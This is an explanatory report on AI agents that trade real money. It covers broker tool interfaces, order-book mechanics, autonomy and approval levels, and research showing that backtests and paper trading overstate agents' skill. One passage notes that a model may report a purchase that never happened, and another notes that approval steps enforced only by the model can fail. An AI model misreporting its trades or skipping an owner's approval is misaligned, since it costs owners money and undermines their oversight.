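# Safety and oversight of language-model agents that trade real money

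## How a language model comes to place a trade

A trading agent is a program in which a language model reads market information, decides what to trade and issues orders through software tools. The model is similar to those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and is often one of them. Computers have sent orders to financial markets for decades, but they followed rules that people wrote. During 2026, several brokers opened their customers' accounts to AI assistants. Someone who has never written code can now type an instruction in ordinary English and have a model trade on it, in some cases without approving each order. Whether this is wise, for how much money and within what limits, depends on how these agents behave when the money is real. The evidence is recent, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how a model's output becomes a purchase at a particular price.

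### From an instruction to an order

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to trade. The harness is everything around the model that shapes its trading: the prompt (the text the model receives), the settings, the displayed data, the tools, any memory of earlier decisions and the software that sends orders. A tool is a function that the model can request by writing its name and inputs in an agreed format. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the prompt for the model to use in its next step.

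Many brokers now offer such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI applications to outside services. The American retail broker Robinhood lists its tools by name on a help page, *Trading with your agent*, so a reader can follow a decision from beginning to end. Suppose an owner tells the agent to buy 300 shares with the ticker ROAR whenever the price falls 2% or more in a day. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes this type of instruction among its samples.

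The agent first calls get_equity_quotes, which returns current prices and the previous close for up to 20 symbols. ROAR closed at $50.00 yesterday and is now at $48.95, down 2.1%. If the owner has asked for it, the agent may also search the news for a reason for the fall. The model must then decide whether the condition holds, but the instruction is ambiguous. "In a day" could mean since yesterday's close or over the past 24 hours. It is also unclear whether the owner wants another 300 shares if the price recovers at noon and falls again at two. A programmer would have had to settle both questions in code before the first trade, whereas the model settles them each time it runs, perhaps differently.

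Once the agent decides to buy, it calls get_portfolio to see how much money is available, and then review_equity_order, which simulates the order and returns any warnings. If the owner has asked to approve trades, the agent shows the details and waits for approval before it calls place_equity_order. Otherwise it places the order directly. The broker's systems check the order (for instance, whether the account holds enough money) and pass it on for execution. Afterwards the agent can look up the outcome with get_equity_orders, or cancel an order that is still open with cancel_equity_order. The lookup matters because it draws on the broker's records, while the model may write "I have bought 300 shares" when it hasn't.

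### What the market does with the order

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the book for ROAR looks like this when the agent's order arrives:

| | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $49.30 | 200 |
| | $49.10 | 100 |
| | $49.00 | 100 |
| Offers to buy | $48.90 | 150 |
| | $48.80 | 200 |
| | $48.60 | 300 |

The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here $48.90, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, here $49.00. The spread is the difference between them, ten cents, or about 20 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one percent). The $48.95 that the agent saw is the midpoint, and nobody in the book is offering to trade at that price.

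A market order takes the best prices on offer until it is complete. An order for 300 shares buys 100 at $49.00, 100 at $49.10 and 100 at $49.30, for a total of $14,740. Each of these purchases is a fill, the execution of all or part of an order at a particular price. An agent that expected to buy every share at the $49.00 ask would have budgeted $14,700. The extra $40, about 27 basis points, is slippage, the difference between the expected price and the actual price. The order has also used up the two cheapest offers, so the ask is now $49.30. A price change caused by one's own orders is called market impact.

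A limit order to buy sets the highest price the buyer will pay. With a limit of $49.10, the agent gets 200 shares at once, and its order for the other 100 joins the book as the new highest bid. Those 100 may fill a minute later or never. An agent that assumes they filled will make its next decision with the wrong count of the shares it owns.

Brokers often send small American retail orders to a market maker, a firm that quotes both a buying and a selling price and earns the spread. The market maker pays the broker for the orders. The Information pointed out that AI agents could raise or lower the value of these orders. If agents trade on news faster than people do, market makers will find their orders harder to profit from and may pay Robinhood less for them. The orders could be worth more if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate.

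So far the agent has paid in full, and the most it can lose is what it paid. Leverage, which is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it, changes this. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position has leverage of ten, and loses $100, a tenth of that money, if the price falls 1%. The exchange will close the position by force, which is called liquidation, before the whole $1,000 is gone. If it requires the trader's remaining money to be at least 5% of the position's current value, liquidation happens after a fall of about 5.3%, when the trader has $474 left behind a position worth $9,474. The trader's result therefore depends on how the price moves along the way as well as where it ends up. If the price dips 6% and recovers by evening, the leveraged trader is left with a realised loss that an unleveraged owner would have avoided.

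### Three ways to try an agent, and two meanings of "live"

A backtest replays past market data and calculates what a method would have earned. In paper trading, the agent trades at current prices with pretend money, and software simulates the fills. In real-money trading, the agent sends orders that execute on a market and change the owner's balance. The $40 of slippage in the ROAR example would actually occur only in real-money trading. Backtests and paper accounts have to estimate slippage with a formula, and a simple formula may fill all 300 shares at $49.00.

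People describe both real-money trading and paper trading as "live", although in paper trading the prices can be live while the orders are simulated. In June 2026 the Swiss broker Dukascopy connected ChatGPT and Claude to demo accounts on its trading platform, so the assistants were paper trading. The headline of Sikder (2026), *Dukascopy Opens Trading Accounts to AI Assistants Using MCP-Based Chat Execution*, could easily suggest that they had begun to move clients' money. Anyone assessing a claim about a "live" result therefore needs to know whether the orders executed.

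Not everyone goes through all the stages in order. When Robinhood (2026) opened its accounts to agents, one use it suggested was backtesting a strategy of buying stocks after unusual falls and then deploying it, with no paper trading in between.

Reports on agents' performance use several common measures. Return is the change in an account's value as a percentage of its starting value. Beta is how strongly that return moves with the market. An account with a beta of 1.5 tends to gain 6% in a month when the market gains 4%. Alpha is the return left after subtracting the part due to the market's movement. If the same account gained 8% that month, its alpha was 2%. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest rate, divided by the variability of returns. Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage drop from a peak in the account's value to a later low. An agent that only holds the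 whole market through a rising month will have a positive return but an alpha of about zero, so return alone is little evidence of skill.

### Who decides

Agents differ in how much they do without a person. The least autonomous only analyse a portfolio or suggest a trade, and the customer does everything else. Much actual use is still of this kind. The broker ThinkMarkets offers a plug-in that lets outside assistants operate a client's account. Its chief executive told Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, that most people use the plug-in for analysis and research, though trading volume from it was rising.

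At the next level, the model proposes a trade and a person approves it. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes an assistant that drafts a trade instruction, which appears in a separate tab of the broker's software. The customer can edit the instruction there, and it becomes an order only if the customer submits it. PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* classes this as "advisory-only". That label slightly understates the model's role, since the model fills in the order and the customer may only have to press a button. How much this approval step protects customers depends on how carefully they read what they approve.

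At the highest degree of autonomy, the model acts alone. Robinhood permits this and warns customers on its help page that an agent told to act without asking can place trades without their confirmation.

Safety also depends on whether the broker's software or the model enforces the approval step. At Interactive Brokers, the broker enforces it, so the assistant cannot skip it. At Robinhood, customers using an outside agent could at first only ask it to show each order and wait for approval, so the safeguard relied on the model following instructions and on any confirmations required by the assistant's own app. A model can misread an instruction to ask first, just as it can misread the size of an order, but a check in the broker's software does not fail in that way. Robinhood has since built approvals into its own system, but Finder, a commercial comparison site, reported in the autumn that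 not all customers with outside agents had them yet.

### How this differs from older trading programs

A conventional trading algorithm follows rules that someone set in advance. One common type splits a large order into small pieces and spreads them over the day in proportion to expected trading volume. A conventional algorithm sends the same orders when given the same data, so if it trades badly, its developers can rerun it on that data, find the faulty code and test a fix. Many of these algorithms include statistical models trained on data, which are hard to interpret but generally still return the same number for the same input.

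With ordinary settings, a language model picks its words partly by chance. Small changes in the prompt's phrasing can also shift its answer, and the company that runs the model may replace it with a newer version. One run of an agent therefore shows only one of the ways it might behave. Adoni reports that in recent public contests with real money, leading models made very different decisions even when given the same instructions.

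The other difference is that an agent has to interpret its instructions. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) contrasts agents with robo-advisers, automated services that ask a customer a few questions, assign a ready-made mix of funds and rebalance it from time to time. An agent told to reduce exposure if volatility rises dramatically has to work out what counts as dramatic and how much to sell. This flexibility is the product's appeal, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do.

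The boundary is not perfectly sharp. For example, Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, suggests using its agent service to examine 30 days of hourly prices, find the hour at which the cryptocurrency ether has tended to be cheapest, and schedule a $20 purchase at that hour every day for two weeks. The model exercises judgement once, and a fixed rule then does the trading, much as in older forms of automated trading.

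### Who offers trading agents

Robinhood began letting outside agents trade for its customers on May 27, 2026. The customer opens and funds a separate account, and the agent can trade only in that account, although it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent by pressing a button. At launch, agents could trade only shares. Robinhood had added options and crypto by the time it published its second-quarter results. It reported that nearly 100,000 customers had agent accounts, which held over $100 million in total, an average of little more than $1,000 each.

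On September 29 Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app, which run on a model the customer chooses from one of several AI companies. These agents need approval for each trade by default, but the customer can turn this requirement off. The company also promised "Loops", standing instructions that an agent would carry out repeatedly around the clock. The product page *Put institutional power to work* still listed them as coming soon at the end of October. By the September announcement, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account, but fetching a price counts as a use, so the figure is a poor measure of trading. Finder later relayed company figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion traded, or about $8,000 per account since the launch. Those customers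 are a little over 1% of the roughly 14 million active users that Adoni gives for the platform.

Coinbase followed on June 11. Its agents can trade crypto and derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of something else and which often involve leverage. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) described a separate account on which users set spending limits before the agent starts. According to Coinbase's launch post, however, customers could either confine the agent to an isolated portfolio or let it use their main account, and a maximum trade size and a spending cap were among the features due "soon". At launch, customers could therefore limit the agent only by limiting the money in the isolated portfolio.

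Scalable Capital (2026), a German bank, opened its accounts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other assistants on August 25, and calls itself the first bank in Europe to do so. An assistant can trade shares, funds and derivatives and set up savings plans, but it cannot deposit or withdraw money. The bank provides cost information before every trade, and the trade must be explicitly confirmed, though it is unclear from the announcement whether an assistant with enough permissions may confirm it. According to the product page, *Agentic Investing*, customers can approve orders in the bank's app and give an assistant read-only, restricted or full permissions. The bank also says that an AI company's own policies may stop its assistant from using some functions, so an assistant may refuse to place a trade. Scalable Capital has not published how many customers use the service.

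Other brokers, including IG and eToro, have taken similar steps, and nine of the ten major brokers and platforms that Adoni counted allow Claude. None of the three companies above takes responsibility for what an outside agent does. Robinhood says in its terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents, though such terms may not fully settle the legal position.

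Large banks and dealers, which have far more experience with automated trading, report a more limited use of AI. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body through which firms in the wholesale markets agree on good practice, surveyed the field in February 2026. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) reports that firms most often use AI as a small part of a larger system. In the order-splitting program described earlier, for example, AI might forecast the day's prices and volumes, while ordinary rules still divide the order and send the pieces. In other cases, AI helps choose the trading venue. People supervise these systems and can step in, and separate controls that do not rely on AI sit between the model and the market. FMSB was not aware of anyone using generative AI, which includes language models, to trade directly.

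FMSB based this account on conversations with its own members, and a firm trying something bolder would have had little reason to mention it. FMSB describes AI that replaces all of the rule-based code, with discretion to invest, trade and monitor the results, as a longer-term prospect. Three months after it published that view, however, Robinhood's retail customers could set up something close to such a system.

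## Why tests on past prices can flatter an agent

Robinhood's suggestion to backtest a strategy and then deploy it relies on the common inference that an agent that made money on past prices has skill, and so should make money on future ones. But past profit shows skill only if the agent knew nothing at each decision that a trader could not have known at the time, the profit came from its choices rather than a rising market, and nobody picked the result because it was the best of many. This is harder to establish for language models, above all because they may have read about the test period during training.

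### What the model remembers

Look-ahead leakage occurs when information from after the decision date reaches the agent in a backtest, through the data or the model's training. A model learns from text written up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. If the cutoff is October 2023 and the backtest covers 2022, the training text included accounts of how 2022 turned out. The harness may show the agent nothing later than March 2022, but the model has already learned what happened in April.

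In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with that October 2023 cutoff, could give the exact closing level of the S&P 500 share index on some dates. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. Leakage can also occur without the model recalling a price. A model that has learned about the 2008 crisis may judge an optimistic 2007 article about housing to be bad news.

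Masking, an obvious remedy that hides names and dates, works poorly on text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's call with investors, with names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and gave the right quarter of 2018.

Prices leave fewer clues about which stock and date they came from. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-Fin, a benchmark built on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. Agents see only prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them. The harness replaces each company with an alias such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number, including in the output of the agent's tools. To check the mask, the researchers gave ten models 200 masked samples and asked which stock and date each sample came from. The best model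 had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

Masking names changed the reasons agents gave for their trades. With real names, the model Step-3.5-Flash bought the distiller Kweichow Moutai partly as a "liquor leader", a fact that appeared nowhere in its data. With aliases, it cited only recent returns and volatility. Its own returns barely changed, however. When it could use research tools, its median return was -2.1% with real names and -1.8% with aliases.

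*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) also found that a model can remember past price moves without profiting from them. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the moves of individual stocks over 20-day windows in 2022 with a correlation of 0.69 to the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. When the model forecast from data, adding the stocks' real names did not improve its forecasts. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, also describes look-ahead bias in news-based return forecasts as modest. A model's memory is therefore a reason to distrust a profitable backtest, but it doesn't prove that the profit came from memory.

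Papers on several early agents reported double- or triple-digit annual returns in backtests. Comparing an agent's results before and after its model's training cutoff can suggest memorisation but may not prove it. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published agents on GPT-4o in two periods when the market rose by almost the same amount, one in 2021 and one in late 2024. Total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, which the researchers attributed to memorisation.

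Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that a model's results can worsen after its cutoff even if it never memorised an outcome, because its legitimate knowledge goes stale. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that were all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched standard methods when prompts simulated the past, but that its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. This could be because ChatGPT no longer had access to the answers, because its information was old, or both.

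### News and prices with the wrong date

The test data can also leak future information to the agent. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. If a company reports its earnings at 16:05 in New York, five minutes after the market closes, the backtest pairs the headline with that day's 16:00 price, and the simulated agent can buy at that price after seeing the news.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline says the company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. With 2026 headlines matched by date and trades priced from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades. With each headline held back until its publication minute and trades starting at the next market opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades. The difference came from trades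 on the 178 headlines published after the close, which earned an average of 103.0 basis points under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second.

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, uses the stricter timing and charges trading costs. It also checks whether the harness leaks future data to the agent. The check replays an agent's recorded answers on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, the harness has leaked future data. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs and found a flaw in the check. The agents traded every fifth day, and in 2026 none of the chosen days was one of their decision days, so the check missed every leak that lasted only one day, including the next day's return placed directly in the prompt. After Wang moved the check to the agents' decision days, it caught all 48 leaks.

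Statistical tests for luck can miss leaks of future data. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) deliberately built a strategy with access to future data. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every test. Such tests flag profits that are too erratic to trust, but a leak can produce very steady profits.

The choice of assets can also introduce hindsight. Wang's 56 stocks are today's largest American companies. An investor who held equal amounts of all of them through 2020 would have earned 40.1%, against 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but nobody had that list in January 2020. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found comparable problems in earlier work. The paper on the CryptoTrade agent justified its choice of coins by their market values in June 2024, although its main tests covered 2023. The paper on another agent, FinCon, considered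 only stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined. Nobody has measured how much either choice raised returns.

### Market exposure mistaken for skill

Even an agent with no knowledge of the future can make money by owning stocks while they rise. Suppose the interest rate is zero, an agent keeps 90% of its money in a typical mix of stocks, and the market gains 20%. The agent should earn 18% without any skill. If it earns 17%, its alpha is -1%, and its choices have cost its owner money even though the account grew. An agent can also profit without skill by following an investing style that does well for a year or two, such as favouring fast-growing companies or recent winners.

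Wang ran six models from four companies through three periods, for a total of 91 runs: the rally of 2026 up to November 11, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten of the 56 stocks, and traded both with real names and "blind", with names and dates hidden. Wang then used a regression to split each run's returns into the part explained by exposure to the market, company size, growth and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning), and the remainder, called alpha.

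No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was -2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from -4.7% to 0.1%. Low exposure to stocks can look like skill when the market falls, as it did in 2022. All six models lost less on average than the market's 18.6%, but blind agents held only 44% of their money in stocks that year. In 2020, the blind agents' changes in exposure didn't help. They had 69% in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

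A year's return is a single noisy number, so Wang also compared each of 9,101 individual purchases and sales with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. Agents without skill would average the 50th percentile, and these averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, so both unusually good and unusually bad runs were somewhat more common than chance would produce. News was of little use to the agents. Removing the headlines in 18 matched pairs of runs changed total return by -0.3 percentage points, with an interval from -3.4 to 2.7. Giving agents headlines about the wrong companies had no significant effect either.

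These results are limited because an alpha estimated from one run has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so it would have had to reach around 14% to count as significant. The average across runs is better evidence than the lack of a significant alpha in any single run. The models were also small or mid-sized, and they received only public information in a single prompt, without tools.

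KTD-Fin addresses some of those gaps. Zhu and colleagues gave ten frontier models research tools and masked data covering 548 trading days from January 2024 to April 2026. Five models beat the index's 36.9% return. The researchers divided returns into a part common to all the stocks, a part due to style, and the rest, which they attribute to stock selection. The table gives results for five of the ten models, in percentage points averaged over repeated runs.

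| Model | Total | Common to all stocks | Style | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | -0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | +40.0 | +11.8 | -14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | +38.3 | +23.6 | -38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | -23.7 | +32.1 | +22.0 | -77.8 |

Nine of the ten agents had negative selection, and the tenth was barely above zero. GPT-5.5 ranked second by median total return but sixth by selection. Selection accounts for most of the difference between the best and worst agents, though the agents' choices mainly lost money. The four agents with the worst selection also traded the most.

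*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, tested 13 models on 20 large American stocks over 82 trading days from March to June 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat simply holding the stocks, but in the paper's results eight of the 13 did so, with returns of up to 2.5% against 0.4%. The test did not include trading costs or adjust for exposure to the market. In other periods, every agent did worse than holding the stocks when the market fell and better when it rose, and GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. Because the rankings changed so much with the market's direction, they are weak evidence of skill.

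### The best of many tries

Suppose 20 agents have no skill, and each takes a test that an unskilled agent passes 5% of the time. If their results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 64%, and a report on that agent alone would look convincing.

Agents make this problem worse because they can do the searching themselves. As Gencay points out, an agent that proposes, tests and refines strategies in a loop may run dozens of backtests before its owner sees any results. Even rerunning the same agent gives different results to choose from. In Wang's tests, two runs of one model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance element, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

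The number of tries to count depends on how many results the researcher could choose from. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations. If each is run five times, reporting the configuration with the best average means choosing from 12 results, while reporting the best single run means choosing from 60. The developers of FinMem, an early trading agent, chose the risk setting that earned the highest return in the test period itself.

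The standard correction is the deflated Sharpe ratio. It compares the winner with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N skill-less tries would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the tries, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The part in square brackets is about 1.9 for 20 tries and 2.5 for 100. Over one year, the annual Sharpe ratios of agents with no skill have a standard deviation of about 1, so the best of 20 such agents, if they are independent, should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 by chance.

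Gencay applied this correction, along with tests on later data, to strategies that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 devised for 453 American stocks and 39 funds, in searches of up to 100 candidates. None of these strategies passed, but simply holding the market did, so the tests were not impossible to pass.

Some researchers disclose the problem without fully correcting it. *VST* (2026), a paper on automated strategy discovery, reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.71 but warns that this is the median of the 20 best among 852 candidate portfolios. Wang's paper has a milder case. One of its main findings is that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent in 2026 and 2020. But Wang tried five rules, and another of them, which bought stocks at new 20-day highs, lost 6.5% in 2026.

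### How often published tests rule these faults out

In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. The median test lasted 12 months, and 38 papers deducted no trading costs. In 51 papers, the test was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff, and 50 of those did nothing to control for memory. Seven papers adjusted a result for the number of tries. Another 23 reported a count, but 13 of those counts covered repeat runs of one configuration.

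Thirteen papers stated a Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0, close to what the best of 20 agents with no skill would show over a year. Those results may reflect skill, but readers can't rule out luck without knowing how many tries were made. Language models coded the papers for the audit, with a second check on 18 papers. Zhang sells research tools in this field.

Xu and colleagues looked more closely at 18 studies, asking whether each had documented six things that an investment claim needs. Leaving out the cases where a question did not apply, their 108 judgements came out as follows:

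| What the paper should document | Papers | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When information became available | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model may remember | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the authors chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection among configurations, and repeat runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Results in different market conditions | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

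The review's text credits four papers on market conditions, but its table credits six. The researchers picked the 18 studies by hand, so the counts may not be typical of the field. When a record is missing, readers also can't tell whether the returns were inflated, or by how much.

### What masking and dating can and cannot repair

Defenders of backtests can reply that these faults are fixable. Zhang and Stadie agree with Lopez-Lira and colleagues that scores alone cannot separate skill from memory, but argue that one outside reference is enough. That reference can be the model's training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge fades gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in errors at that date points to leakage. The reference can also be an older model whose training ended before the test period. Researchers can use its results to measure how much performance changes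 through staleness alone, then subtract that change.

They tested both methods on pairs of otherwise identical models, training one of each pair on leaked answers. The methods found leakage in that model and none in the other. In frontier models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that a simple before-and-after comparison would have flagged as suspicious. This is good evidence that the repair works for forecasting questions. A trading account yields fewer independent outcomes near a cutoff, so a jump would be harder to see. Small leaks also matter more than one might expect. If memory moves a forecast halfway towards the true outcome, the squared error falls by three quarters.

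A researcher can also time information to the minute it was published, separate alpha from exposure, and count every try. Wang and Zhu's team each did much of this, and most of the apparent skill disappeared. Repaired backtests are therefore better at exposing false skill than at proving real skill.

One difficulty with hiding names from an agent is that it can change how the agent trades. In 43 pairs of runs, Wang found that agents had a beta 0.21 higher on average when they saw real names than when they traded blind. Beta was higher with real names in 38 of the pairs. A blind test would therefore have understated the market risk these agents would take in use. Showing real names on old data, however, lets an agent use what it remembers from training. Only data from after the training cutoff avoids both problems, and there is little of it for a new model. By the time a year of data has accumulated,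 the company that runs the model may have replaced it.

Test periods are also often too short to distinguish skill from chance, and masking does not help with this. Given the standard error in Wang's study, it would take about 52 years of data to distinguish a true alpha of 2% a year from chance. Gencay likewise concludes that confirming a moderate edge takes decades of data or a very broad set of assets. Repeating the test with more random seeds shows how much the agent's own behaviour varies, but every repeat uses the same market history. Prices in that history also do not respond to the agent's orders.

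## Simulated orders compared with real ones

An agent that paper trades cannot have read about tomorrow's prices, so paper trading avoids the leakage that spoils many backtests. But it shares another weakness with them, which is that no exchange executes the orders, so the software has to simulate the fills. The simplest rule fills every order immediately, in full, at the latest closing price. Xue (2026) points out in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* that many tests of language-model agents use this rule without discussing it.

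### What a simulator has to assume

Anyone building a more careful simulator must choose a starting price, such as the last trade, the midpoint or the ask, and set the fees and the delay between the decision and the order's arrival, during which the price can move. They must also assume how many shares were available, what happens to an order larger than that, and how far the order itself moves the price.

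In the simulator that Xue used, time runs in fixed periods, each with a closing price and a trading volume. A delay moves the order to a later period. An order to buy q shares then follows two formulas:

shares filled = min(q, ρ × V)

price paid = close × [1 + spread/2 + s₀ + κ × (shares filled / V) + λ × v]

V is the number of shares traded in the period, and ρ is the largest fraction of that volume one order may take. For a purchase, the simulator starts with the closing price and adds half the spread, a fixed slippage s₀, market impact that grows with the order's share of the volume, and an amount based on the price range v (the period's high minus its low, divided by the close). For a sale, it subtracts these amounts instead.

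Suppose an agent tries to buy 10,000 shares when the closing price is $50, in a period when 100,000 shares change hands and the price ranges over 1%. One of Xue's settings has a spread of 20 basis points, limits an order to 5% of the volume, and sets s₀ at 2 basis points, κ at 0.15 and λ at 0.1. The agent gets 5,000 shares, and the simulator cancels the rest of the order. It pays 97 basis points more than the close, or about $50.49 a share: 10 for half the spread, 2 for fixed slippage (s₀), 75 for market impact (κ × 5%) and 10 for the price range (λ × 1%). An order for 100 shares would fill completely and cost 23.5 basis points, including 1.5 for impact. Impact therefore hardly matters to a customer with $1,000 in an agent account, but it can be the largest trading cost for a fund.

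Even a detailed formula leaves out the other traders. Suppose an agent has an order waiting to buy ROAR, the stock from the earlier example, at $48.90. A simulator may fill the order whenever the price touches $48.90. On a real exchange, buyers who offered that price earlier usually come first, so if the price only touches $48.90 and recovers, the agent probably gets nothing. It is most likely to get its shares when heavy selling is about to push the price below $48.90. Because of this effect, which traders call adverse selection, the orders that fill are worse, on average, than the ones that don't, and a simulator that fills both will overstate the agent's profit.

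### A profit on paper and a loss on the exchange

Costs of this size matter because the expected gain on a short-term trade is small. Suppose the assets an agent buys rise by an average of 20 basis points before it sells them, or $20 on a $10,000 position. Fees for the purchase and sale total 11 basis points, so a simulator that charges only fees reports an average profit of 9 basis points, or $9. If real orders also lose 6 basis points to slippage on the purchase and another 6 on the sale, the agent loses an average of 3 basis points, or $3.

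After 1,000 such trades, the paper account shows a gain of $9,000 and the real account a loss of $3,000, although the agent predicted prices equally well in both. The agent loses money if slippage exceeds 9 basis points per round trip, and the simulator's designer had to guess how much slippage there would be. An investor who buys once and hopes for 8% over the year would hardly notice the same 12 basis points. The danger is greatest for agents that trade often, as many language models do without restraints.

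### The same prices under six sets of assumptions

If slippage cost every agent the same, a simulator that ignored it would overstate all their returns but still rank them correctly. Xue tested this by running twelve trading policies on identical price paths and changing only how their orders filled. Seven policies were simple rules, such as buying and holding, following recent price trends, or allocating money at random. In the other five, a language model gave each asset a score from -1 to 1, and ordinary code turned the scores into a portfolio.

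The prices were synthetic, so no model could have memorised them. They were calm, highly volatile, or prone to sudden jumps, with ten price paths of each type. Each policy started with $100,000, could trade two assets, and made 12 decisions per run. All 12 policies were run on every price path under six execution settings, for a total of 2,160 runs.

The near-ideal setting filled every order immediately, with a small commission and 2 basis points of slippage. The default setting added a one-period delay, market impact, a volume limit of 5%, and the possibility of partial fills and rejections. Each of the other four settings modified the default. One widened the spread to 20 basis points, one lengthened the delay to three periods, one cut the volume limit to 1%, and one made all three changes and doubled the market impact.

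Xue ranked the policies by average Sharpe ratio in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the near-ideal and default settings, tau was 0.82 on calm prices, which means that about 6 of the 66 possible pairs swapped. On highly volatile prices it was 0.21, and about 26 pairs swapped. The volatile-market rankings were as follows:

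| Policy | Rank with near-ideal fills | Rank with default fills |
|---|---|---|
| Risk parity (less money in riskier assets) | 1 | 6 |
| Buy and hold | 2 | 3 |
| Trend following | 3 | 9 |
| Minimum variance | 4 | 8 |
| Random allocation | 5 | 10 |
| GLM-5 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 7 |
| Signal-weighted allocation | 11 | 11 |
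| Mean reversion (betting that moves will reverse) | 12 | 12 |

With near-ideal fills, simple rules took the first five places, and allocating money at random beat every language model. With default fills, language models took four of the first five places. Someone who ran only one test could have concluded that simple rules were better, or that language models were, depending on the test. Neither conclusion would have been sound, because the policies' scores were close and their confidence intervals overlapped widely.

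DeepSeek's average return rose from 5.0% to 7.6% when its fills got worse. Xue suggests that delays and rejections stopped some costly rebalancing, which would help policies that trade less.

The choice of measure also made the rankings fragile. When Xue ranked the policies by total return, tau on volatile prices was 0.70. The Sharpe ratio also depends on how much returns vary, which is hard to estimate well from only 12 returns. Suppose a policy's 12 returns average 1% with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and a late fill changes one of them from 1% to -2%. The total return falls from about 13% to about 9%, but the ratio of the average to the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.75, because the average drops to 0.75% and the standard deviation doubles to 1%.

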